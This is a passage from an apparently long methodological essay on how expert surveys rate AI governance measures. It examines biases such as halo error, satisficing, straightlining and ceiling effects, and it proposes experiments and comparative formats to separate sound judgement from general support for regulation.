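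Slovic and colleagues report an unpublished experiment in which wording affected support for an airport safety measure. Separate groups rated their support from 0 to 20. Average support was 10.4 when the measure was described as saving 150 lives, but 13.6 when it was described as saving 98% of 150 lives. Saving 85% of 150 lives, which is fewer than 128, also received slightly more support than saving all 150, at 10.9, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that 98% is obviously close to the best possible result, whereas people have no clear sense of how good it is to save 150 lives. They also cite research in which the number of lives mattered more when people compared several options directly.

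Experts on AI may have the same difficulty with a fall in annual risk from 0.30% to 0.24%. The figures are hard to evaluate without a comparison, so an expert might rate the measure by whether it sounds worthwhile. Researchers could test this by asking one group of experts how much mandatory audits of the three largest AI companies would reduce risk, and another group the same question about the thirty largest. If both groups gave the same estimate, budgets and the declining value of additional lakes could not explain it, because the experts would be estimating risk, not deciding how much to pay. But the identical estimates could be reasonable if the experts think that only the three largest companies can build a dangerous model.

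### Probability, desirability and importance in a European survey

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate how probable and how desirable eight possible developments in AI policy were, from 1 to 5. Several concerned the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and the AI Office, which helps to enforce it. The study was a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements about policy. Its 29 participants came mostly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions, with only three from industry. Up to 22 of them rated the developments in the first round, in spring 2024.

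| Possible development | Average probability | Average desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| The AI Office becomes a powerful enforcer | 3.23 | 3.91 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.10 | 3.70 |
| Public infrastructure and open systems become central to EU success in AI | 3.09 | 3.95 |
| Robust global AI governance exists by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
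| The EU sets up new forms of citizen participation | 2.82 | 4.14 |
| Safety concerns lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| EU regulation drives companies and skilled workers abroad | 2.64 | 1.86 |

Experts did not consistently rate the more desirable developments as more probable. They thought global governance was the most desirable development on the list but gave it slightly less than an even chance, and they rated the most probable development as the least desirable. The correlation across the eight averages is −0.41, but it shouldn't be taken too seriously because leaving out the first row changes it to 0.59. The more robust finding is that the six developments that would strengthen or vindicate governance average 3.90 for desirability and only 2.97 for probability.

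The experts were therefore able to favour a policy without scoring it highly on every question. But "probability" here means the chance that something will happen, and an expert can consistently believe that a global treaty is unlikely and that it would prevent many disasters. The gap between support and probability therefore does not show whether the experts would separate their support for a treaty from their estimate of its effect on risk.

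Ojanen and colleagues also asked experts to rate importance, but for different items, so the ratings can only be compared loosely. In the second round, experts rated six factors that might keep EU regulation up to date. They rated resources for the AI Office and national authorities highest, at 4.44, although experts in the first round had rated the AI Office's chance of becoming a powerful enforcer at only 3.23. The risk-based approach scored 3.61 for importance, close to its 3.70 for desirability. Only 12 of the 19 people in the second round had taken part in the first, so some of these differences may come from the change of panel.

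The panel rated citizen participation the second most desirable development in the first round, but ranked it last in importance among five aspects of governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts put technical regulation first when they have to choose, but the average ranks are too close to support much interpretation. They ran only from 2.81 to 3.14, less than half the spread that 21 people ranking at random would typically produce. Some respondents also commented that they considered many of the options in the ranking questions equally important.

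Two of the eight developments come closer to testing the affect heuristic. Whether the AI Act's approach will prove future-proof partly concerns how well the law works, and whether EU regulation will drive companies abroad concerns its drawbacks. An expert who answers from general support for the regulation should rate the first likely and the second unlikely, and an opponent should do the reverse. The two ratings would then be negatively correlated across experts, as perceived risk and perceived benefit are. This correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, only from the experts' individual answers.

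As a group, the experts favored regulation but did not assume that a law would succeed. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, but in the first round only about a third had thought the AI Act's approach was likely to be future-proof. This is weak evidence against the affect heuristic, since some experts may have doubted the Act because they wanted a stricter law.

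### Whether support or belief comes first

To find out whether general support drives estimates of risk reduction, researchers need to ask the same experts about both. Neither Schuett and colleagues nor Uuk and colleagues did this. Williams and colleagues did, but about nuclear policies.

Suppose an AI survey found that experts who favour regulation expect larger effects from every measure. The affect heuristic would explain the correlation, but experts may also favour regulation because they believe the measures work, in which case their ratings could be sound.

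The correlation could also arise if neither caused the other. Suppose one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both think audits would remove a fifth of it. The first expects audits to reduce the risk by 2 percentage points, and the second by 0.02. The first will probably also support regulation more strongly, because the danger seems greater. Asking for the relative change in risk would remove this source of correlation, but not others, such as trust in government.

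Experts' own explanations cannot show which came first either, their support for regulation or their belief that the measures work. Many would sincerely say that they support regulation because the measures work, and many would be right. But the students who saw the cold lecturer were just as sincere when they said that his accent had made them dislike him, and the experiment suggests that mostly their dislike of him had made them dislike his accent.

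Experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could tell a random half of a panel that audits would also make it easier for hospitals to buy AI products, then ask everyone how far audits would reduce the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic. This benefit makes audits more attractive but no better at preventing pandemics, so a higher estimate in the informed half would suggest that liking a measure raises estimates of its effectiveness. A second experiment could give half the panel new evidence that audits catch dangerous models and check whether their support for regulation rises. Both effects might well appear, because people can come to like a measure because it works and still overestimate how well it works.

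Researchers could also include a measure that should have almost no effect on the stated harm, like the toxicologists' tiny doses. For instance, requiring advertisers to label AI-generated images should do almost nothing to prevent a pandemic. If supporters of regulation expected this rule to cut the risk by 10% and opponents expected no change, a belief that regulation generally works would not explain the difference well, unless the supporters could describe how the labels would help.

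## Long questionnaires, easy answers and limited scales

An expert who neither favors nor opposes regulation can still give thirty measures nearly the same score, because working out a separate answer for each is tiring and repeating the last one is easy. If two measures both deserve the top score, even an expert who considers each one carefully can't show that one is far better than the other. Survey researchers have studied these problems for decades, mostly among the general public.

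### Satisficing

Satisficing means giving a good-enough answer without thinking the question through. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, took the term from Herbert Simon's work on decision-making and applied it to surveys. They expected people to satisfice more when a question is difficult, when they have less ability or practice at that kind of thinking, and when they have little motivation, for instance near the end of a long interview.

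To rate third-party audits carefully, an expert has to recall how audits have worked in other industries, imagine how an AI catastrophe might begin, judge whether an auditor would notice in time, and choose one of five answers. Then the expert has to start again with incident reporting. A tired expert may rush or skip these steps.

The simplest shortcut when rating a list of measures is to choose an answer for the first and repeat it, perhaps changing it when a measure stands out. Another is to agree by default, and Krosnick and Alwin cite research in which many people agreed with statements regardless of their content. People may also choose the first acceptable option. An expert who has to choose ten measures from 27 might tick the first ten that seem sensible, which would favour measures near the top unless the researchers shuffled the list.

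Automatic agreement is hard to detect in the surveys of AI experts. All 50 statements that Schuett and colleagues used recommended a safety or governance practice, so an expert could agree with every one without contradicting themselves. A statement such as "AGI labs should release powerful models without outside checks" would have exposed some of this agreement.

Default answers can also create correlations between unrelated opinions. Krosnick and Alwin describe a study that asked Americans whether Russian leaders really wanted to get along with the United States and whether Arab nations were really working for peace with Israel. The two answers were strongly related, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers offered a "no opinion" option and excluded people who chose it. Both large surveys on AI measures offered an "I don't know" option, which should have helped, though some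 experts may be reluctant to choose it in their own field.

### Repeated answers in grids

Survey researchers often present a list as a grid, with the items as rows and the possible answers as columns. They call it straightlining when someone gives the same answer in every row.

Krosnick and Alwin analysed a 1980 survey in which about 470 American adults rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% gave the same rating to all but one or two. "Important" was an easy answer to repeat because the qualities were all desirable, as most proposed AI measures are.

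These flat ratings hid a real disagreement. Some people value independence in children and others value conformity, but the correlation between the two values was only −0.12 in the full sample. As Krosnick and Alwin removed people who had barely varied their ratings, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47. Similarly, a few flat raters on an AI governance panel could hide a split between experts who prefer licensing and those who prefer voluntary codes.

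The amount of straightlining depends heavily on the items. Schonlau and Toepoel (2015), in *Straightlining in Web survey panels over time*, studied a Dutch panel whose members answer online surveys every month. Straightlining was far more common on questions about 11 kinds of performance than on questions about confidence in 16 institutions. Much of the straightlining on the performance questions was probably honest, since someone who never goes out can truthfully answer "no" to all of them, while hardly anyone has exactly the same confidence in all 16 institutions.

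People who rush also straightline far more often. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, analysed answers from 5,523 members of the same panel and counted an answer as too fast if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question. One grid had eight statements about immigration, including that a mix of cultures was welcome and that there were too many people of foreign origin. Almost a third of the people who answered this grid too fast straightlined, compared with fewer than 1% of the others.

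| List | Respondents | Same answer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 13 qualities in a child | American adults | almost 10% |
| Attendance at 11 kinds of performance | Dutch panel, first year | 14.5% |
| Confidence in 16 institutions | Dutch panel, first year | 1.0% |
| Confidence in 16 institutions | Dutch panel, seventh year | 3.1% |
| Eight statements about immigration | Dutch panel, too fast | 32.4% |
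| Eight statements about immigration | Dutch panel, others | 0.9% |

Zhang and Conrad stress that this relationship is only a correlation. Haste and straightlining may both come from unwillingness to make an effort.

Several studies have found worse answers late in long questionnaires. Herzog compared a long questionnaire, which 1,050 American high-school seniors completed in 1978, with five shorter ones. Respondents were more likely to give identical answers to large sets of items towards the end of the long questionnaire. These identical answers affected correlations within a set much more than correlations between sets, so an AI survey that puts all its measures in one large grid is particularly exposed to this effect. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) cite Galesic and Bosnjak, who similarly found less variety in grid answers near the end of online surveys. Roberts and Eva, in *Data Quality in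 telephone surveys and the effect of questionnaire length*, used interviews of about 30, 45 and 60 minutes in four European countries and also found that later questions got poorer answers.

A longer list does not always produce more straightlining. Jones (2024), in *The impact of grid format questions on survey responses*, describes an experiment by the polling company YouGov in which 5,000 adults rated six or 12 statements about religion and government. The longer list produced less reliable answers and more blanks, but less straightlining. Jones attributes the reduced straightlining to the longer list having more statements that favoured separating church and state, while most of the others favoured a Christian nation. People repeated their answers less as they saw more of these opposing statements. Lists of AI measures usually have no opposing statements to interrupt a run of agreement.

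Jones found no significant difference in straightlining between a grid and a series of separate screens. But in two experiments, Roßmann, Gummer and Silber found that people took longer and distinguished more between items when they saw them one at a time (*Mitigating Satisficing in Cognitively Demanding Grid Questions*).

### Whether experts satisfice less

The evidence on experts is indirect. In Krosnick and Alwin's data, people with more education varied their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.25. Zhang and Conrad defined persistent speeders as respondents in the fastest quarter of the panel in both halves of the questionnaire. Under their statistical model, among men with only primary schooling, persistent speeders straightlined on about three times as many grids as other men. Among men with university degrees, the ratio was only about 1.3.

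Experts also care about AI policy, but interest in a subject may not lead to much more careful ratings. Krosnick and Alwin expected parents to distinguish between the qualities of a child more carefully than other people do, but the parents did not. Experts are also often busy, and Uuk and colleagues suspected that some senior people did not have time for their survey.

Practice at answering surveys may even increase straightlining. In the Dutch panel, straightlining on the 16 institutions roughly tripled as respondents answered the same questions over seven years. Some AI governance experts also answer surveys repeatedly.

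Experts would probably give the same rating to different items less often than the public if both groups answered the same questions, but experts get much harder questions. No expert has seen an audit prevent an AI catastrophe, for example, whereas most adults asked about children's manners have seen both well-mannered and badly mannered children.

### Time and effort in the expert studies

The median respondent to the survey by Schuett and colleagues took 11 minutes. The 51 experts gave 2,285 answers, or about 45 each, so the median time allows around 15 seconds per answer before subtracting time for definitions and other questions. The 50 statements contain about 990 words, or 20 each. At 300 milliseconds per word, reading a statement takes six seconds, so the typical expert had about nine seconds to think about each answer.

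The median expert was therefore not speeding by Zhang and Conrad's definition. Nine seconds is too short to work out from scratch how audits might prevent a catastrophe, but many experts would not have needed to. Zhang and Conrad cite research in which people with firmer attitudes answered faster, and someone who has worked on audits for years may need only a moment to say whether labs should commission them.

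The published figures also rule out widespread straightlining. Of the 38 experts who rated whether labs should notify other labs before a deployment, only four strongly agreed, so at most four can have strongly agreed with everything. In the whole survey, only three experts somewhat agreed with risk assessment before deployment, and one did not agree with it. At most eight of the 38 can therefore have given the same answer throughout. The others may still have switched between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree" without much thought.

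The optional statements may have improved the data, since a tired respondent who can skip a question has less reason to repeat an answer.

Uuk and colleagues asked much more of their experts, who had to give 108 ratings, could explain each set of ratings in a comment box, and then had to choose ten measures. The 76 who finished wrote around 120 pages of comments, an average of more than a page and a half each. Another 29 started but did not finish, and the researchers excluded their answers. Uuk and colleagues call the survey "long and demanding" and think its wide scope made some experts feel unqualified to answer all of it.

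The questionnaire's length may not be the main reason people dropped out. In *Surely Shorter is Better*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) tested questionnaires of about 50 and 35 minutes in Austria and found only a slightly higher response rate for the shorter one. The 76 people who stayed may have been more patient than the 29 who left, which would make their ratings more careful. They may also have been more committed to regulating AI, which could make their ratings uniformly high.

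The layout may have affected which distinctions the experts made. For each measure, they saw a table with the four risks as rows. They could easily compare how well audits would work against cyberattacks and against discrimination, but had to remember earlier answers to compare audits with incident reporting. This may partly explain why they distinguished between risks at least as clearly as between the most popular measures.

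In the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, the median participant reported spending nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words. Many of these respondents said particular policies would have no effect, whereas respondents to the 11-minute survey rarely disagreed with anything. The studies also covered different subjects, recruited different people and asked different questions, so the extra effort may not explain this difference. The nuclear respondents made many other forecasts too, so it is unclear how much of the nine hours they spent on policies.

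The extra effort also didn't make the policies stand out more. Differences between policies accounted for a smaller share of the variation in experts' answers than differences between practices did in the 11-minute survey. Nobody appears to have run the experiment needed to find out what effort does, which would involve randomly assigning AI experts to rate, say, ten or fifty measures and comparing their answers about the ten that both groups saw.

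### No room above "strongly agree"

An expert might believe that audits would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 30% and that background checks on senior staff would cut it by 3%. If both seem clearly worthwhile, the expert will strongly agree with both, and each will score 2 on a scale from −2 to 2. If a hundred experts share these beliefs and answer the same way, both averages will be 2. The scale gave the experts no way to express the tenfold difference, so no analysis of the ratings can recover it, a problem called a ceiling effect.

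Average ratings near the top of the scale can still separate weak measures from moderate ones, because experts differ in how readily they strongly agree, but they may leave moderate measures tied with the best. If half the panel strongly agrees with any measure that cuts the risk by at least 2%, and the other half strongly agrees only at 5% or more and otherwise somewhat agrees, background checks will average 1.5 and audits 2. A third measure that cuts the risk by 6% will also average 2, although audits are five times as effective.

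This problem probably affected the survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which more than half of respondents strongly agreed with 28 of the 50 practices. The small workshop survey that Uuk and colleagues ran before their main study left more room for higher ratings. No measure got the highest rating, "extremely effective", from a majority of participants, although the organisers had told them that a measure could deserve it without eliminating all risk on its own. The two surveys are too different for a strict comparison, but people may well be more sparing with "extremely effective" than with "strongly agree".

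A careful expert who thinks all the measures are excellent and a tired one who ticks "strongly agree" every time will give identical ratings. Comments and response times might distinguish them.

### Wording that lets experts imagine different measures

Schuett and colleagues asked experts to rate the statement that AGI labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and the average rating was about 1.6. One expert might consider a model sufficiently dangerous when it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and another only when it can copy itself and evade shutdown. A third might think that no model will reach that point for decades. All three can strongly agree with the statement, although they would disagree about whether to pause a particular project.

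Other statements left similar gaps. Fifteen of the 50 concerned "powerful" models, and experts had to decide for themselves which models counted. Experts also rated a statement that labs should take "adequate" measures against espionage, which almost nobody could oppose because inadequate measures are by definition not good enough.

Vague wording makes the ceiling effect worse. For example, an expert might think that registering large training runs would cut the risk by 0.5% if companies only filled in a form, and by 6% if officials inspected each run. If the statement doesn't specify which version is meant, the expert may imagine inspections and strongly agree. If experts imagine a good version of every measure, more measures get the top rating, and the ratings no longer show how those measures differ.

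When a measure leaves out details, some experts will imagine a bad version of it. Schuett and colleagues deliberately did not specify which "appropriate state actor" should receive registrations, and they suspect that this uncertainty lowered the rating. Experts may picture a competent regulator or an office that leaks company secrets, depending on how much they trust governments. General support for regulation can therefore influence the ratings even when each expert carefully judges the measure they imagined.

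Uuk and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by giving their experts fuller descriptions and instructions. But the researchers acknowledge that assuming good execution may have made the measures look more effective than they would be in practice. In the earlier workshop survey, they had explicitly told participants to imagine a "comprehensive and well-executed version" of each measure. Some experts in the main survey wanted concrete scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, because a measure that stops an amateur may not stop a government.

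The experts were responding to more than wording, though. Schuett and colleagues phrased their statements on security standards and enterprise risk management in much the same way, with two named frameworks as examples and a note that labs should adapt them to AGI. Yet the average rating was about 1.5 for security standards and about 1.0 for enterprise risk management. Researchers could measure the effect of vagueness by giving half a panel the statement about "appropriate" restrictions and the other half a specific list of restrictions.

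## When similar ratings are correct

Experts who think carefully about every measure may still rate them all alike, because the measures' effects are similar or depend on the same thing, such as a competent regulator.

### Measures that depend on the same regulator

Suppose that a measure's effect is the chance that a regulator enforces it, *q*, times the cut in risk if the regulator does, *e*:

effect = *q* × *e*

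Two experts agree on *e* for three measures, including safety thresholds, which are levels of risk at which a company must stop developing a model. They also agree that companies' voluntary filtering of dangerous requests would cut the risk by 12%, whatever the regulator does. They disagree only about *q*, which expert A puts at 80% and expert B at 20%.

| Measure | Cut if it works as intended | Expert A | Expert B |
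|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 30% | 24% | 6% |
| Safety thresholds | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Incident reporting | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| Voluntary filtering | 12% | 12% | 12% |

For the three measures that need a regulator, the difference between the experts' overall levels accounts for 91% of the variation in their estimates. Neither expert has made a mistake in reasoning, although an analyst might suspect halo error. An agreement scale would hide even more of how the measures differ. If both experts count a measure as effective when it cuts the risk by at least 10%, A will agree that all three are effective and B will disagree that any are, even though both think audits would reduce the risk one and a half times as much as incident reporting.

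B's low estimates could still be useful to an official. If B is right, choosing audits over incident reporting gains two percentage points, while raising the chance of enforcement from 20% to 80% would add 18 points to the effect of audits alone. Because the experts view the regulator differently, A ranks voluntary filtering last and B ranks it first.

Some evidence suggests that AI experts think about enforcement. Participants in the workshop that Schuett and colleagues held during their survey made enforcement a central theme, and suggested that a third party should check whether labs follow best practices. The survey's statements did not specify who would enforce them, so each respondent had to guess. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume a competent regulator, but several replied that the measures' effectiveness depended on big "ifs", such as whether anyone could verify compliance.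 Experts who still had these doubts when rating the measures had a reason to give most of them lower ratings.

### Dangers that are tiny or out of reach

An expert who thinks the danger is negligible should expect any measure to change the risk by almost zero percentage points. But the same expert can still expect audits to remove a larger share of that tiny risk than incident reporting would. Believing the danger is negligible therefore justifies similar estimates of the absolute change in risk, but not of the relative change.

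Relative changes will also be near zero if the expert thinks that policy can't affect most of the risk. Suppose an expert believes that 95% of the risk comes from secret military projects that no AI law would cover. Then no measure in the law can cut the total risk by more than 5%. If audits, safety thresholds and incident reporting would remove 30%, 25% and 20% of the other 5%, they would cut the total by 1.5%, 1.25% and 1%, which would get the same rating on most scales.

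The two beliefs call for different policies. If the danger is negligible, the government can spend its money elsewhere, but if it is large and these measures can't reduce it, the government may need a treaty or better preparation for a disaster. An official who sees only thirty answers near zero can't tell which policy the expert would recommend.

### Lists of measures that already looked promising

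Researchers tend to choose governance measures that already show some promise. Uuk and colleagues' criteria included whether a measure had a "plausible connection" to reducing the risks, whether experts had recommended it for similar risks, whether it had worked in related settings, and whether some companies had already adopted it. Schuett and colleagues drew their statements from what labs were doing or planning, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. A measure that most specialists considered useless was unlikely to make either list, so it is unsurprising that specialists approved of most of the measures they rated.

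Selection can also make the measures on a list more alike. If the effects of a large pool of proposals followed a bell curve and researchers could identify the best tenth, the standard deviation within that group would be about 41% of the pool's. Researchers can't select so precisely, so the real narrowing is probably smaller.

The effects of proposed measures may not follow a bell curve. If a few proposals are many times more effective than the rest, selecting the best ones may hardly reduce the relative differences between them. Under a power law, a distribution with many small values and a few enormous ones, the best tenth would differ from one another in the same proportions as the whole pool. Nobody knows which distribution better describes AI governance measures. Careful selection therefore explains why experts would consider nearly every measure worthwhile, but it is a weaker reason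 to think the measures are equally good.

Lists that include more contentious policies get more opposition. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked 1,028 elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 2023 whether various federal policies responding to AI would benefit the country. Majorities supported several policies, including stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining for workers at risk from automation (76%), regulation to make AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%) and bias audits of AI used in hiring (52%). But 58% disagreed that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be beneficial, while 24% agreed. More officials opposed than supported wage subsidies and a ban on police use of facial recognition.

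Most of the officials (64%) agreed that the government should regulate AI, but they did not approve of every policy on the list. Most also did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, so people don't need much technical knowledge to reject a policy they recognise from other political debates.

The survey of officials differs from the expert surveys mainly in how much outright opposition it found. Support for data privacy rules was 56 percentage points higher than support for a basic income, the same gap as between the most and least popular practices in the survey by Schuett and colleagues. But no practice in that survey met with more than 16.2% disagreement. The two surveys also differed in other ways. The officials were politicians, mostly Republicans, and each saw only five of the 15 policies, so they had less reason to tire. A basic income is a response to unemployment,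 not a way to prevent accidents. The comparison suggests that researchers can't tell how readily experts would reject a measure until they include some that many people oppose.

### Effects that depend on what else is in place

There is no single answer to how much audits would reduce the risk if their effect depends on other measures. Audits and a company's own risk assessments might catch the same dangerous models, or each might catch models that the other misses. Other measures depend on each other. For example, incident reporting may achieve nothing unless someone has the power to suspend a dangerous model, and that power may be useless if nobody reports incidents. The table shows cuts in the original risk for three pairs of measures.

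| Relationship between two measures | Either one alone | Either one added to the other | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| They catch the same models | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| They work independently | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| Each is useless without the other | 0% | 40% | 40% |

In the first row, an expert who imagines a world without other safeguards should answer 40% for both measures. An expert who assumes, when rating each measure, that the other is already law should answer 0% for both. Each expert's ratings are flat and correct for the world they imagined, even though the two disagree on both measures.

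Some measures in the survey by Uuk and colleagues overlapped or depended on one another. The survey described a ban on high-stakes uses as requiring know-your-customer checks, which were also a separate item. Another item was an outside assessment of how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, which would be pointless if the company did no such tests. The published list describes both sharing safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe) and transparent governance structures as disclosing to a regulator how a company makes high-stakes decisions. The identical descriptions may be an editing mistake, but an expert who saw them should have given both measures the same ratings.

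The experts were asked to assume that each measure was legally required, which they could have read as one measure at a time or all 27 at once. Under the second reading, the effect of audits, for example, is the extra risk from repealing them while keeping the other 26 measures. That effect could be very small for every measure on a list with many overlapping safeguards.

A shared regulator also creates overlap. If the effects that expert B estimates at 6%, 5% and 4% were independent, the three measures together would cut the risk by 14.3%. But B thinks there is an 80% chance that the regulator enforces none of them. In the other 20% of cases, all three work and together remove 58% of the risk, so the expected cut is 0.2 × 58%, or 11.6%.

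### Separating halo error from true halo

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether anyone can separate halo error from true halo. *Rating Delay* (Tallarigo, 1988) describes William Cooper's 1981 view that true halo was probably fairly high in job performance, because the tasks within a job tend to be similar. Cooper called correlation that isn't real "illusory halo" and thought it could arise when people's beliefs about which qualities go together shape how they remember someone's work.

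To distinguish real similarity from halo, researchers need to know the true scores. They have approximated these by filming scripted good and bad performances and asking experts to study and score the films. In one of Cooper's studies, ordinary raters watched such films. The correlations between their scores for different qualities closely matched those in the true scores (*r* = .89), and matched people's beliefs about which qualities were similar less closely (.55). The raters had therefore picked up much of the real structure. But they scored each film immediately, which left little time for memory to distort their ratings, and critics objected that the experts who set the "true" scores might share the raters' preconceptions.

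In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, Murphy and Reynolds found that raters responded only weakly to true halo and overestimated correlations only when the true correlations were small. If the same holds for AI governance, strongly correlated ratings are less likely to be exaggerated when the measures really share a bottleneck.

By 1993, Murphy and colleagues considered every major part of the traditional view wrong or problematic, including the ideas that halo error is common, that it inflates correlations and that it does harm (*Nature and consequences of halo error*). But four years later, Solomonson and Lance found that raters used both what they remembered of a person's behaviour and their general impression of the person, and that the two influences were independent. The amount of halo error was unrelated to the amount of true halo. AI experts could likewise be right that all measures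 depend on the regulator and still rate every measure higher because they like regulation.

Later research supports the view that both kinds of halo exist. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, combined 90 years of studies and found that a general factor remained after they controlled for halo error and three other sources of measurement error. Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, in *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, made illusory halo easier to see by having four groups of raters each score students' essays on a single criterion while a fifth group scored them on several. They found evidence of illusory halo when one person gave several scores, but also that the criteria measured at most two distinguishable things.

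That design would need changes for AI governance. Essay researchers can correlate one group's scores for one criterion with another group's scores for a second criterion because both groups read the same essays. AI regulation is a single subject, so there is no set of cases across which to correlate scores. Researchers could instead write thirty accident scenarios and ask one group of experts to judge how much audits would have helped in each, and another group to judge how much incident reporting would have helped. If these judgements correlated at 0.3 across scenarios, but at 0.7 when the same experts judged both measures, a general impression would probably be part of the reason for the higher correlation.

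Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, argue that existing methods can't tell whether similar scores come from similar criteria or from the rater's bias. They propose a mixture model, which assigns raters to hidden groups based on their patterns of scores. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, applied it to two sets of writing scores, and *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds data on how long raters took. Researchers developed these models for raters who each score many people, whereas an AI expert usually rates each measure once.

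Researchers also cannot identify experts prone to halo error in one survey and discount their answers in the next, because halo error seems to depend heavily on what people are rating. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo errors were moderately stable when the rater watched the same performances again, but the stability fell to about .20 when the performances changed.

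### Whether correlated ratings are less accurate

Even a perfect measure of how strongly ratings correlate might not show how accurate they are. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* (1989) combined ten studies, with 1,096 participants, in which researchers could compare ratings with true scores. The average correlation between accuracy and the usual measures of halo, leniency and restricted range was .05. If these patterns were good signs of inaccuracy, the correlation would have been clearly negative. Balzer and Sulsky also concluded that measures of halo were unrelated to accuracy.

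Halo may improve some kinds of accuracy and reduce others. In Tallarigo's experiment, raters whose scores for different qualities correlated more strongly were better at ranking the qualities by average level, the closest equivalent to ranking governance measures, but worse at ranking the people overall. Raters whose correlations were far from the true ones, in either direction, were worse at ranking the qualities. However, a 1987 study by Kozlowski and Kirsch, which Tallarigo describes, found that raters with more halo were worse at ranking the qualities.

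One explanation for the positive results is that raters' beliefs about which qualities go together are often right. A rater who saw that someone was well organised in meetings, but didn't notice how they planned a project, may guess correctly that they planned it well. An AI expert who knows little about whistleblower protections may judge them by how other reporting rules have worked. These ratings will correlate, and they may be more accurate than independent guesses.

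These findings do not show that similar ratings of AI measures are accurate. Nobody has true scores for how much each measure would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so researchers cannot check the ratings against true scores, as psychologists did with films.

### Tests that would distinguish the explanations

Researchers can still look for cases in which sound reasoning and a general attitude lead to different answers, such as a measure that could hardly affect the stated harm. Labels on AI-generated advertisements, rated as a defence against a pandemic, are an example. If experts A and B differ only about enforcement, both should answer zero, because 80% and 20% of zero are both zero. If A answers 8% and B answers 2%, their disagreement about enforcement can't explain the difference.

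But a tired expert who repeats the previous answer would also rate the useless measure too highly. The test can therefore show that something other than sound judgement influenced the ratings, but not whether it was a general attitude or satisficing.

Another test is to change one feature that should affect only some of the estimates. Researchers could tell half the panel that the regulator has a 20% chance of enforcing the law and the other half that it has an 80% chance. In the enforcement model, estimates for audits, safety thresholds and incident reporting should be four times as high in the second group, while the estimate for voluntary filtering should stay the same. If the higher chance of enforcement makes AI governance as a whole seem more appealing, the estimate for filtering should rise too.

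If the estimates don't change, the experts may have ignored or disbelieved the new information. Researchers could reduce this ambiguity by choosing features that experts call important. Some experts who commented in Uuk and colleagues' study said that auditors must be independent. If a similar panel gave the same estimate whether the company chose and paid the auditors or the regulator appointed them, that answer would be hard to defend as careful judgement.

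Besides asking experts to rate each measure, researchers could also ask how much they support AI governance in general, how large they think the danger is and how likely they think enforcement is. If beliefs about danger and enforcement explain why ratings move together, general support should add little to predictions of the ratings once the analysis accounts for those beliefs. If support still predicts higher ratings across the whole list, including for measures that don't depend on a regulator, a general attitude becomes a more likely explanation.

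The survey of local officials is a partial version of this test. Hatz and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats were more supportive of a wide range of policies. Different beliefs about danger are therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. But the survey had no question about enforcement, and Republicans may expect less from government agencies. The officials were also judging whether policies would be beneficial, which depends on values as well as effects.

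Imprecise questions can make general support look influential when it isn't. Suppose that experts' ratings depend only on their beliefs about enforcement, that these beliefs correlate at 0.6 with general support, and that the survey's question about enforcement has a reliability of 0.7. Even after the analysis controls for answers to that question, support one standard deviation higher will predict ratings 0.24 standard deviations higher, because support is correlated with the part of enforcement beliefs that the question failed to measure.

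Statistical corrections for halo can also remove sound judgement. *Difficulties in the Statistical Control of Halo* criticises a method that subtracts the effect of a rater's overall evaluation from each specific rating, because this inevitably removes some real differences. If an expert supports AI regulation because the measures work, subtracting the effect of that support would discard part of what the expert knows about the measures.

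## Pairwise comparison, ranking and other forced choices

An expert who likes AI regulation may overrate both audits and the registration of large training runs, but this bias favours neither when the expert is asked which would reduce risk more. Comparative formats, in which respondents choose between measures or rank them, rely on this. Most of them also prevent a tired expert from giving thirty measures the same answer. However, researchers cannot tell from the comparisons whether any of the measures is worth adopting unless they add a fixed point of reference.

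### What cancels in a comparison

In the rating model, expert *i*'s rating of measure *j* is the sum of the overall average *μ*, the expert's general level *a*ᵢ, the measure's average advantage *b*ⱼ, the expert's particular view of the measure *c*ᵢⱼ, and noise. Subtracting the same expert's rating of measure *l* gives

*x*ᵢⱼ − *x*ᵢₗ = (*b*ⱼ − *b*ₗ) + (*c*ᵢⱼ − *c*ᵢₗ) + (*ε*ᵢⱼ − *ε*ᵢₗ)

The terms *μ* and *a*ᵢ cancel out. Suppose an expert would rate audits 3 and registration 2 on their merits, and general support adds one point to each. The ratings become 4 and 3, so audits are still one point ahead. If support adds three points, both ratings reach the maximum on a five-point scale and are equal, but the expert would still pick audits in a direct comparison.

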